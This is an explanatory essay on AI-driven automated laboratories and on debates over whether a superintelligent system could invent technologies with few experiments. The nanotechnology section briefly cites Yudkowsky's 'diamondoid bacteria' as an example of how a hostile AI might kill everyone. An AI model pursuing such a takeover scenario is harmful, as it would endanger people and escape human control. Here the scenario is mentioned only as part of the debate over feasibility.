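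The idea of an automated laboratory is older than LLMs. According to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, the computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues described the design of a "robot scientist" called Adam in 2004 and reported its first discoveries, about the genes of baker's yeast, in 2009. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that Adam gave each competing hypothesis a probability and chose experiments that would distinguish between them. Its successor, Eve, looked for drugs. Eve's most significant discovery, according to *Genesis* (2024), was that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites.

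Adam and Eve could run only the kinds of experiment their builders had prepared. LLMs can read papers and write new protocols, so the same loop can now cover a wider range of work.

### More experiments, faster experiments and better experiments

A laboratory can learn faster by running more experiments at once, by finishing each one sooner, or by getting more information from each. Robots mostly help laboratories run more experiments at once.

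Suppose a company wants to test 60 compounds in a six-month animal study, and it has the staff and space for 20 at a time. It needs three batches, which take 18 months. If robots fed and weighed the animals, the company might test all 60 together and finish in six months. Even with capacity for 600 compounds, the study would still take six months. In general, k experiments that each last t, run n at a time, take ⌈k/n⌉ × t, where the brackets mean rounding up, so the total is never less than t. If chemists use the results to design better compounds and test those too, each further round adds six months.

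Automation shortens an experiment if much of the time is spent pipetting, carrying plates between machines or waiting for staff to arrive in the morning, but it doesn't reduce the time a tumour takes to appear.

How much information an experiment gives depends on how well the software chooses it. A yes-or-no experiment with a probability p of giving a yes yields on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. That is one bit when p is 50% but only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Ten experiments are enough to find the one true hypothesis among 1,000 if each rules out half of those that remain. Testing the hypotheses one by one would take about 500 experiments on average. Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so evenly, but good choices still make many experiments unnecessary. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a 2021 system that optimised an enzyme test after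 trying only 7% of the possible combinations.

An agent can shorten even the animal programme by choosing better compounds to test. If it finds a good compound in one round instead of three, the company saves a year.

### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shows that software can now manage a long sequence of laboratory work. *Nature* published the study on 4 November 2026. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version. A user types a request in ordinary language. Four LLM agents plan the experiment: one writes the procedure, one searches the literature, one checks which reagents are in stock, and one suggests changes after a poor result. Two others turn the procedure into code and run it on the instruments.

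Connecting laboratory instruments is usually slow work for engineers, because each machine has its own commands. In AutoDNA, an agent reads the manuals and breaks each machine's functions into simple commands, such as setting a temperature, each with a written description. The agent needed these descriptions to write code that ran; without them, it wrote only vague outlines of a program. It also worked out that the tubes needed lids during heating and noticed a missing step, without which empty wells would have gone to the instruments.

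The longest task was to write digital data into DNA, store it and read it back. In the earlier version, this took 162.9 hours and 9,365 operations on 25 instruments, and people only refilled the reagents. Nakamura's *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (2026) gives 11,382 operations for the version in *Nature*. Both versions recovered the data correctly. A sequence this long needs very reliable steps. If each of 9,365 operations had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the system could not retry any, only about 39% of runs would finish.

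Strauss, Carmean and colleagues had already presented an automated DNA storage system in *Microsoft and UW demonstrate first fully automated DNA data storage*, but AutoDNA is more general. The same platform also ran diagnostic tests, and its agents improved its method for making DNA by comparing two washing liquids, adding a detergent and raising the concentrations of several ingredients. The average yield reached 97.7% for each letter added, about as good as that of a procedure that human experts had optimised. But at that yield, only about 10% of strands 100 letters long would be complete, because 0.977¹⁰⁰ is 0.098.

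Wu and colleagues also report a large gain in speed, but it comes from running experiments side by side, and the chemical reactions took as long as before. The scheduler merged similar procedures and cut one set of experiments from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7, a factor of 3.6. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) gives a factor of 3.2 for the published version. People still restock the laboratory and maintain the machines.

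### Cheaper protein from OpenAI and Ginkgo

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran far more experiments, all of one simple kind. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe using GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, to look for a cheaper way to make protein outside living cells. The method mixes the contents of broken-open bacteria with DNA, salts and other ingredients. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts to reduce the cost per gram of a protein whose green glow makes the yield easy to measure.

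Each plastic plate held 78 mixtures in four copies, along with controls. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. After each round, GPT-5 received the yields, wrote notes on what it had learned and designed the next plates. In six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 28,000 mixtures on 480 plates, only two of which had serious design errors. The cost fell from the best published figure of $698 per gram to $422, and the yield rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

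People deserve a good part of the credit for the savings. Judging from the published figures, the cost of a litre of mixture fell by about $390, and the ingredients GPT-5 varied account for only about $65 of that. Most of the rest came from using less bacterial extract and less DNA, in amounts fixed by the standard protocol. GPT-5 did find mixtures that gave more protein despite these reductions. But halfway through, Ginkgo's scientists improved the extract and changed the DNA, while GPT-5 gained internet access and a copy of the paper whose record it had to beat. The results then improved sharply, but it is not known how much each change contributed. The earlier record also came from a different laboratory, so the two results were not tested side by side.

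Staff also made each experiment more informative. Copies of the same mixture often differed by more than 40%, as recorded in GPT-5's early notes. Ginkgo's scientists diluted some ingredients and reformulated others so that the machines could dispense them accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Getting the same precision from the noisier plates would have taken more than five times as many copies.

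Each batch needed about 20 hours of incubation, so six rounds could in principle fit into a week. They took six months, although the last three took only two months, so a faster reaction would have saved little time. People did much of the remaining work. They prepared extract and DNA, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had specified, and wrote every robot protocol.

The laboratory also measured a stand-in for the real goal. The small wells of the plates let in less oxygen than the 2 ml tubes that the researchers used for the final comparison, which they did partly by hand. The mixture that was cheapest in tubes produced 0.29 grams per litre in the plates, while two others produced more than 0.7, though the measurements for those two were noisy. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six were visible on a standard gel. A company that wanted a different protein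 would probably have to repeat some of the search.

### New hypotheses about yeast

The yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where King now works, automates the choice of questions as well as the design of tests. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, started from a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast. A logic program found patterns in it, such as a group of mutant strains that all tolerate a certain chemical poorly. A statistical model then linked the patterns to the amounts of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, inside the cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that yeast with more of the amino acid arginine would tolerate lithium better.

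LLM agents designed the experiments, and robots grew the yeast with different amounts of the chemical and the amino acid. For each of five amino acids, the laboratory tested the hypothesis that the model weighted most heavily. It also followed up one result with a new hypothesis about a related molecule.

For three of the nine hypotheses the study lists, the yeast's tolerance changed as predicted. For another three it changed in the opposite direction, and for the remaining three the result was unclear. A coin toss would also predict the direction correctly in about half of the clear cases. The sample is too small to show that the predictions are useless, but it gives little reason to trust the other 1,900 or so without testing them. The experiments still revealed effects that the researchers believe are new, such as arginine making caffeine more toxic to yeast.

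Automation works well for these yeast experiments because yeast is cheap and grows quickly, so testing a wrong hypothesis wastes little money or time. People prepared solutions, reviewed the experiments for safety, moved some plates and carried files between machines that were not on a network. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that King and his colleague Ievgeniia Tiukova expect such systems to assist scientists for now instead of replacing them.

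### Robin and a treatment for blindness

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, automates the reasoning, while people do the lab work. It searched for existing drugs that might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness (Ghareeb, 2026). The system uses two LLMs from 2025, o4-mini and Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia (2026). *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper on 19 May 2026, a year after the preprint.

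Robin read the literature, proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away waste, and suggested drugs and a way to test them in cells. Scientists ran the tests, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next tests. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* therefore classes the system as semi-autonomous. Robin's leading candidates included ROCK inhibitors, which block an enzyme that helps control a cell's shape. FutureHouse (2025) reports supporting results in human retinal cells and a second possible approach, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

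The idea's originality is debatable. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse said that, as far as it knew, nobody else had proposed this use of ROCK inhibitors, but that the finding was not a bold leap like those AI has made in the board game Go. Elemento argues, in a commentary cited by Clinical Laboratory International, that the confirmed hypotheses mostly recombine known facts, but such recombination can still produce a useful drug.

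The larger difficulty is that Robin's loop covers only the quick tests. Researchers can test in a dish whether cells clear waste faster, but they have to study patients to learn whether the treatment preserves sight, and macular degeneration usually develops over years. Nature Asia notes that the treatment still needs preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### GNoME, the A-Lab and the dispute over new materials

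In materials science, two papers in *Nature* in November 2023 raised expectations. In one, Google DeepMind described GNoME, a neural network trained on approximate quantum calculations (DFT) of crystals. GNoME proposed 2.2 million crystal structures and predicted that about 380,000 of them would be stable. In the other, researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that the lab's robots had made 41 of the 58 new compounds they attempted in 17 days.

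Both claims of novelty were challenged. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. Researchers also can't tell from a prediction of stability how to make a crystal or what it would be useful for.

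The A-Lab's robots made real materials, but its software misidentified many of them, so making samples faster would only have produced more mistakes. The laboratory mixed and heated powders, then identified the product from the way it scattered X-rays. Josh Leeman and colleagues rechecked the results in 2024 and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which two elements share the same sites at random. The predictions had placed each element in its own sites, and the two arrangements can give very similar X-ray patterns. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that *Nature* later corrected the A-Lab paper.

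The A-Lab has continued to improve and now also tests battery materials. Sisson estimates that it works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

Newer companies have more money but have shown less in public. Periodic Labs, founded by a former OpenAI research leader and one of GNoME's creators, raised $300 million in 2025. One of its goals is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, but it doesn't appear to have announced one. Lila Sciences runs what it calls "AI Science Factories" for chemistry, biology and materials. Its *Building the agent driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit* explains that the company trains reasoning models on data from these laboratories and hopes that one model can apply insights from one field to another.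 The plan is plausible, but outsiders can't judge it without measured results that they can reproduce.

### Why making a new molecule is still hard

Laboratories can make almost any short piece of DNA by repeating the same few reactions in a different order, but no such general method exists for most small molecules. *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (Coley, 2026) argues that chemistry has enough ideas but too few ways to make and test them. Some molecules take months or years to make, and those that AI ranks highest often disappoint once made.

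Coley helped to build a robotic platform that made drug molecules by following AI-designed recipes, but it worked only within narrow limits. Written recipes leave out details that a robot needs, and ingredients may be sticky, thick or quick to break down. Failures also add up over a long recipe. If each of ten reactions works at the first attempt 90% of the time, all ten do so only 35% of the time. A chemist who sees a reaction fail can change the solvent or take another route, whereas a robot needs suitable equipment for each alternative.

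He calls today's best automated laboratories "fenced-in explorers", because they move quickly but can test only what their equipment allows. Expanding that range takes human effort. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, designing an experiment for a robot called Big Kahuna can take a scientist and an engineer several weeks (PNNL, 2026). The effort is worthwhile if the robot then repeats the experiment thousands of times, but not if the scientist wanted to try something once. AutoDNA can write its own control code, which could reduce this work, at least for instruments that are already connected.

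Good written advice may not be enough for people either. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology procedures. About 5% of those with help from mid-2025 LLMs completed the main sequence, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Which experiments become cheap

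Automation helps most with short experiments that use standard containers, need similar handling each time and give a clear number. Enzyme engineering fits this description well. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a system that took three rounds to find a DNA sequencing enzyme that made 37% fewer errors than a commercial one.

| Experiment | What limits its speed | What automation changes |
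|---|---|---|
| Mixing liquids to make a protein | Preparation, and about a day of incubation | Thousands of mixtures per round |
| Growing yeast with different chemicals | A few days of growth | Many hypotheses tested with little labour |
| Heating powders to make a known type of material | Furnace time and identifying the product | Work continues at night, but experts must check surprising results |
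| Making a complicated new molecule | Finding a series of reactions that works | Little, unless the reactions suit the equipment |
| Turning stem cells into mature cells | Weeks of growth | More conditions per batch, with less risk of contamination |
| A six-month animal study | Six months of waiting | More compounds at once, but no earlier result |

Even quick experiments cost money. Smith and colleagues found that materials, not staff, made up most of the cost in their laboratory. Running ten times as many experiments will therefore cost nearly ten times as much, unless the laboratory uses smaller volumes or cheaper ingredients.

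When experiments are slow, an automated laboratory needs to get as much information as possible from each round. In 2022 Genki Kanda and colleagues in Japan reported that a robot had searched for better ways to turn stem cells into retinal cells. It tested 143 of about 200 million possible combinations of settings in 111 days, and the best scored 88% higher than the starting method on a measure of how well the cells had matured. Because the cells took weeks to develop, the algorithm picked a whole batch of conditions at a time. The long wait also meant that a faster robot would have saved almost no time, while an algorithm that needed one fewer round would have saved weeks.

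## Whether a far more capable system could do without most experiments

If choosing better experiments can save a laboratory weeks, a far more capable system might save years. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts the effects of AI, argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, splits this claim in two. First, AI systems would have to become far better than human experts, which Epoch finds quite plausible once they automate AI research. Second, a shortage of expert workers would have to be the main thing holding technology back, which Epoch is much less sure of.

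The strongest case for the second part has three premises:

1. People have drawn only a small share of the possible conclusions from the data they already have.
2. Known physics settles much of what can be built.
3. A better mind needs fewer experiments, because it chooses more informative ones.

### Unused evidence, known physics and better experiments

Scientists sometimes overlook what is already in print. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described how fish oil changes the blood, while another described the opposite changes in Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. Almost nobody had connected the two. Swanson found the idea by reading, but doctors still needed a trial to test it. A small one later found that fish oil helped some patients.

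Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about AI, takes the first premise much further in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second. After about seven weeks they have sent roughly half a megabyte, which turns out to be a picture of another universe. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By the fifth, an unusually clever human race understands that universe's physics well enough to predict the picture almost exactly.

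Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any person, could have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame of a webcam video of a falling apple.

Information theory allows a system, in principle, to identify a theory from very little data. One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so n bits can single out one hypothesis among 2ⁿ. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner considers every theory that a computer program could express. It gives a program k bits long an initial weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so about k bits of perfectly informative evidence would bring that theory to roughly even odds. If a program for the laws of motion took 10,000 bits, half a megabyte would be about 400 times the necessary evidence. But this method,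 called Solomonoff induction, needs unlimited computing power, and real data are rarely close to perfectly informative.

The second premise underlies what Eric Drexler calls exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what could be built before anyone can build it. An exploratory engineer needs only one workable design, not a prediction of how every design would behave. The engineer can therefore avoid poorly understood effects and leave wide margins for the rest. An invention agent could likewise limit itself to designs it can simulate accurately, but it would give up some performance, just as thicker walls made the aluminium tube too heavy.

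Today's systems offer some support for the third premise. GPT-6 Astra measured a plate's properties accurately with a simulator that left out some of the physics, because it chose experiments in which the missing physics had little effect. Well-chosen experiments can also narrow down a long list of hypotheses quickly, but only if the true one is on the list.

### Many theories fit a falling apple

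In reply to Yudkowsky's example, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in 2023 that each new frame of a falling apple mostly repeats the one before, so frame 21 adds little to the first 20. The frames also fit many theories. The apple might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen planet about 10^25 times as heavy as anything in view.

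A video of two apples would even seem to count against Newton's law of gravitation, because they fall side by side without moving towards each other. Under that law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7×10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. In ten seconds, the attraction would move each apple about a nanometre. (The post gives a tenth of this distance, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

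In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational pull of lead balls weighing about 160 kg, using a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. In titotal's view, deduction needs observations like this one, which isolate the effect being studied.

Yudkowsky has a partial answer, since he claimed only that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, perhaps not at the top. A mind with both theories on its list would know which measurement could distinguish them. The history of general relativity also partly supports him. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting by roughly 40 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 without a new experiment. A better mind might have done so decades earlier, but it would still have needed the long record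 of telescope observations.

The two sides disagree less than the apple example suggests. titotal accepts that an AI could deduce the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same information, and that no real system would start with only three frames of video. An invention agent would start with most of the scientific literature. Whether it could do without most experiments depends on whether the missing facts follow from known ones.

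Some of the facts that experiments provide could, at least in principle, be calculated instead. The stiffness of a perfect crystal follows from the laws that govern its electrons, so enough computation could replace the measurement, though the computation needed rises very steeply with the size of the structure being modelled. Other facts are accidents of history, such as the length of the longest crack in a particular casting or the range of immune systems among a drug's future patients. An agent can't work these out by reasoning alone, so it has to measure them or find a design that works without knowing them.

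### Skill without practice

Even an agent with all the relevant facts might lack skill. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks AI companies have nothing for them to practise on. A system that learned more from each example would still need examples, and the internet contains plenty of finished computer code but mostly advice and commentary about other kinds of work.

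The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an AI system that improves itself in isolation to get better at its benchmarks without getting much better at the real tasks. He argues that it can't simulate the missing practice because it can't check whether the simulation is right. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, where he spends weeks planning a strategy that turns out to be useless within five minutes of play.

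Most of Reed's examples involve markets, politics or war, where success depends on what other people want and do. Engineers face the same difficulty when they design a comfortable chair, but much less of it when they design an antenna, because Maxwell's equations let an agent practice accurately at almost no cost. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, which worked because a computer can apply the rules exactly. Reed's objection is therefore strongest for problems that are hardest to simulate accurately.

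A system might start with little practice, learn on the job and overtake the experts after a few attempts. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a fast learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. If he is right, invention agents will improve much as LEAP 71's rocket software did, through corrections after each firing. That would be slower than improving inside a data centre, but it could still be quick by aerospace standards.

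### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) takes a position between these two. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects the idea that these copies would transform the world in seconds or days, because hardware and experiments take time. He finds it equally implausible that they would add very little.

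Amodei asks what each extra unit of intelligence would add, much as an economist asks what one more worker would add. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could similarly limit the gains from more intelligence.

| Limit | Example | How it might loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Tests in a dish could replace some animal studies |
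| Missing data | Physicists have many theories of particles but too few measurements to choose between them | Someone could build a larger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another soon become unpredictable | Very little, although averages may still be predictable |
| Human constraints | Trial rules, habits and the behaviour of governments | Better-designed trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
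| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

He expects these limits to hold back even a very intelligent system at first, but expects it to find ways around many of them later. The order and speed would differ by field.

He is optimistic about biology. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

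CRISPR is a good example of an overlooked opportunity, but somebody did eventually find it. A biologist in 1990 would have needed experiments to distinguish it from thousands of other curiosities, most of which led nowhere. Ten times as many new tools would also not immediately give patients ten times as many medicines, because each medicine would still need clinical trials.

On the forum LessWrong, some readers of Amodei's essay thought he was too cautious because they saw no reason for AI to stop a little above the level of the best people. They also suggested that nanotechnology or humanlike robots could remove the limit on experiments, and that robots alone could make experiments at least ten times faster. Amodei partly anticipates this criticism in a footnote, where he accepts that AI will probably help to build better AI but expects the other limits to reduce the benefit. Robots would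 still have to wait for cells to grow. Nanotechnology might help more, but someone would first have to develop it in ordinary laboratories.

### Rockets, satellites and the Wright brothers' gliders

Spaceflight is the best historical case for working from known physics. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁)

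Here v is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the rocket's mass at the start, and m₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone. Escaping Earth's gravity takes a speed of about 11.2 km/s, ignoring air resistance and the fuel lost in fighting gravity on the way up. Hydrogen and oxygen produce an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s in a real engine, so every kilogram that escapes requires about 13 kg at take-off. Gunpowder, with an exhaust speed of about 1 km/s, would require about 73,000 kg.

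Tsiolkovsky could estimate exhaust speeds because chemists had already measured how much heat burning hydrogen releases. He concluded that liquid-fueled rockets could reach space but gunpowder rockets could not. Epoch AI points out that the first rocket reached space 41 years later.

Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation showed what a rocket needed but not how to build one. The rocket that reached space in 1944 burned alcohol, and engineers did not successfully fly a stage that burned liquid hydrogen until 1963. A calculation can also rule out only the options that somebody thought to include. The failure of gunpowder did not show that all solid fuels were useless. Chemists later invented much better ones, and in 1961 a rocket with only solid-fuel stages put a satellite into orbit.

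Epoch AI's other example is Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, who proposed in 1945 that three satellites could relay radio signals around most of the world. Newton's laws imply that a satellite about 35,800 km above the equator takes one day to circle Earth, so it stays above the same spot. The first such satellite followed 19 years later. Clarke was right about the orbit, but he had expected crewed stations. Epoch AI concedes that it picked these examples because they succeeded, and that the record might look much worse if all the failures were included.

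Wilbur and Orville Wright also began with published data, but with less success. In 1901 their second glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They had calculated the lift from a coefficient of air pressure, 0.005, that engineers had relied on since the 18th century, and a table of lift by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal.

That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings. They estimated the coefficient at about 0.0033, which meant the standard value overstated lift by roughly half. Lilienthal's table was fairly accurate for his own wings, but the brothers' wings had a different shape. They used their own tables to design their 1902 glider, which performed about as they had calculated, and they made their first powered flights in December 1903.

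A better reader might have avoided part of this trouble, because the American scientist Samuel Langley had published a value close to 0.0033 in 1891. But the reader could not have told from two conflicting figures alone which was right, and nobody had a table for the Wrights' wing shapes.

Better calculation could have replaced more of the wind tunnel testing. Physicists had known the equations of airflow since the 1840s, but the tunnel was partly a substitute for a calculation that nobody could yet do. A modern computer can predict the lift of such wings well, except near a stall. As computing improves, an invention agent can skip experiments of this kind, but it will still need experiments that supply facts missing from both the equations and the literature, such as how rough a new printer leaves the inside of a narrow channel.

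### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology would build things by placing molecules or atoms one at a time. Drexler's 1991 doctoral thesis used known physics to design belts, gears and arms at that scale, and is perhaps the most ambitious work of exploratory engineering. In the early 2000s, two theorists inspired by Drexler started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which proposed a machine that might fit on a desk and turn natural gas into products made of diamond-like materials. A factory that could also copy itself would multiply quickly, so Yudkowsky has used "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-copying machines of this kind, as an example of how a hostile AI might kill everyone.

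titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked at what happened when researchers tried to take the first step. A tool tip was to carry two carbon atoms to a diamond surface, let them bond to it, and withdraw without them. Quantum calculations predicted that the atoms would bond readily. The difficulty came when the tip pulled away, because keeping hold of the atoms took less energy than leaving them behind. In one simulation, a tip containing germanium failed four times out of five and a silicon version failed every time. A later and more detailed simulation predicted that the germanium tip would always succeed, which titotal finds hard to believe.

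The experiments never got far enough to settle the matter. The collaboration had one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months, the team had only a few images of the diamond surface, which were too blurred to show whether two atoms were in the right place. On silicon, a researcher can repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. The team moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch.

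The collaboration had hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030. At the current rate of research, titotal expects them to take at least 60 years, if they are ever built. In titotal's view, an AI could speed up the calculations, but people would still have to prepare samples, order parts and find out why the last experiment failed.

Critics replied that one small project reveals little about what millions of superhuman researchers could do. They also pointed out that diamond was only an example. Living cells are already molecular machines that copy themselves, so an AI might start from proteins or altered bacteria. Drexler had proposed proteins as a first stage, and AlphaFold has since made part of that route easier.

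The critics are right that the failure of one route does not rule out the others, but that failure should lower confidence a little, because the people who believed most in the technology had chosen that route. Cells also have limits that the imagined machines were supposed to escape. For example, the essay *grey goo is unlikely* notes that a shortage of iron often restricts the growth of algae and bacteria.

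It is harder to say whether greater intelligence would have saved those ten months. Moriarty had warned in a debate in 2004, before he joined, that even the simplest of the proposed reactions was close to impossible in practice. He knew from experience how often a molecule sticks permanently to the tip. A system with his judgement might have started with silicon. To go further, it would have needed accurate predictions for surfaces that almost nobody has measured, and two simulations had already given conflicting results for a single pair of atoms.

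### Albert and the invented worlds

Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, tested whether AI systems can find a law that appears in no book, which would be impossible if they could only recombine what they had read. At the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, they built Albert, a group of LLM agents, and put it into five simulated worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world had about five rules, which differed from the laws on Earth.

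Albert had three to six simulated instruments in each world. One agent explored, another proposed hypotheses and experiments, a third chose which hypothesis to test, and a fourth ran the experiment. The cycle repeated until the third agent judged its theory complete or 24 hours had passed. Each model had three attempts per world, and the researchers counted the rules it found in its best attempt.

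GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the world of cause and effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash found two in the chemistry world and every rule in the world of cause and effect. In each of the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules, so GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of roughly 25 overall. There were some rules that no model found. Scores had risen sharply in the six months before the test, and stronger models have appeared since.

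These results count against the strongest form of Reed's argument, since the models discovered rules they could not have practised. They also show how far those models were from Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner. A world with five rules is much simpler than a cell, and the instruments were simulated, so Albert never had to wait for anything to grow. The scoring was also lenient. It took the best of three attempts, which raises the figures, and it did not penalize wrong rules, so Albert could include guesses in its theory. A real inventor who can't tell the three true rules from two false ones may build something that fails.

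A second test shows that the system with the best results does not always use the fewest experiments. Albert had to choose the amounts of 40 ingredients in an imaginary alloy, with noisy measurements and a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. When the agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run. GPT-5.4 used about 35, or about 22 when it could also keep notes on strategy from earlier runs. The Gemini models tended to write large optimisation programs, some of which ran out of time, while the GPT models made small changes to their best result so far. The third premise holds only if a system tries to save experiments and is clever enough to do so.

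### Estimating one technology at a time

General arguments about intelligence can't settle whether Cotra's forecast is right, because a spacecraft and a nanofactory have different requirements. In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed that researchers study one technology at a time. They would define the technology precisely, state their assumptions about the AI systems (how many there are, how fast they work and what machines they control), and estimate how long development would take or what resources it would need. They could then vary the assumptions to see how much the estimate changes.

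To answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, Epoch first estimates whether a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could develop a technology in a few years. If they could, a billion smarter systems could too. If they could not, the estimate would at least identify the obstacle that greater intelligence would have to overcome.

For many technologies, the number of experiments that must be done one after another probably matters most. If each round takes a month, a two-year deadline allows only 24 rounds, however many laboratories work in parallel. Moriarty's team spent ten months trying to get a clear image of diamond before giving up. To meet Cotra's deadline for nanotechnology, an AI would have to cut the number of rounds, shorten each one, or find a route that avoids the slowest ones.

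Energy is an obvious obstacle for the spacecraft. Accelerating one tonne to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4×10¹⁹ joules, about an eighth of the electricity the world generates in a year. The growth of energy supply is therefore a good subject for Epoch's method, and it is also the subject of the only public example Epoch could think of. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would be 8,192 times as large after a year.

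A system that powers its own growth cannot double in less time than it takes to generate the energy used to make it. Today's silicon panels typically take several months to a year and a half to do that, so Binder's result depends on equipment that takes far less energy to make. Factories, mines and the supply of land would also have to double every few weeks, and a delay in any of them would slow the rest.

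## Which fields are likely to yield first

Epoch AI's method requires a detailed study of each technology. A rougher comparison can cover whole fields, because in every field an invention agent's progress depends on how quickly, cheaply and accurately it can test whether a design works.

### Five properties of a field

- The cost of a test is what the agent spends to score one candidate, usually in a simulator or a quick laboratory test.
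- Predictive validity is the correlation between scores in that cheap test and performance in real use.
- The time per real test is how long it takes to build a design and find out whether it does its job.
- The harm from a failed test covers injuries, wrecked equipment and lost money, beyond the price of the test itself.
- The completeness of the specification is how much of what people need they have written down in a form that someone can test.

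A simple formula connects most of them. Suppose that a design that has passed the cheap test works in reality with probability p, that each real test costs c, and that each failure does further damage worth h. If the attempts are independent, the expected cost of reaching a design that works is

(c + (1 − p)h)/p

Higher predictive validity and a more complete specification both raise p. Suppose a rocket firing costs $100,000 and a failed one destroys equipment worth $1 million. With p at 50%, the expected cost of reaching a successful firing is $1.2 million, and with p at 90% it is about $222,000. If each build takes three months, the expected time falls from six months to about 3.3 months. For an antenna whose prototype costs $500 and harms nothing when it fails, the expected cost at 50% is only $1,000, so a mediocre simulator is good enough.

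The cost of the cheap test matters separately, because it limits how many candidates the agent can screen before anyone builds one.

### Wei's claim about checkable tasks

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier it is to verify answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, likewise considers verifiability the best guide to what AI can automate.

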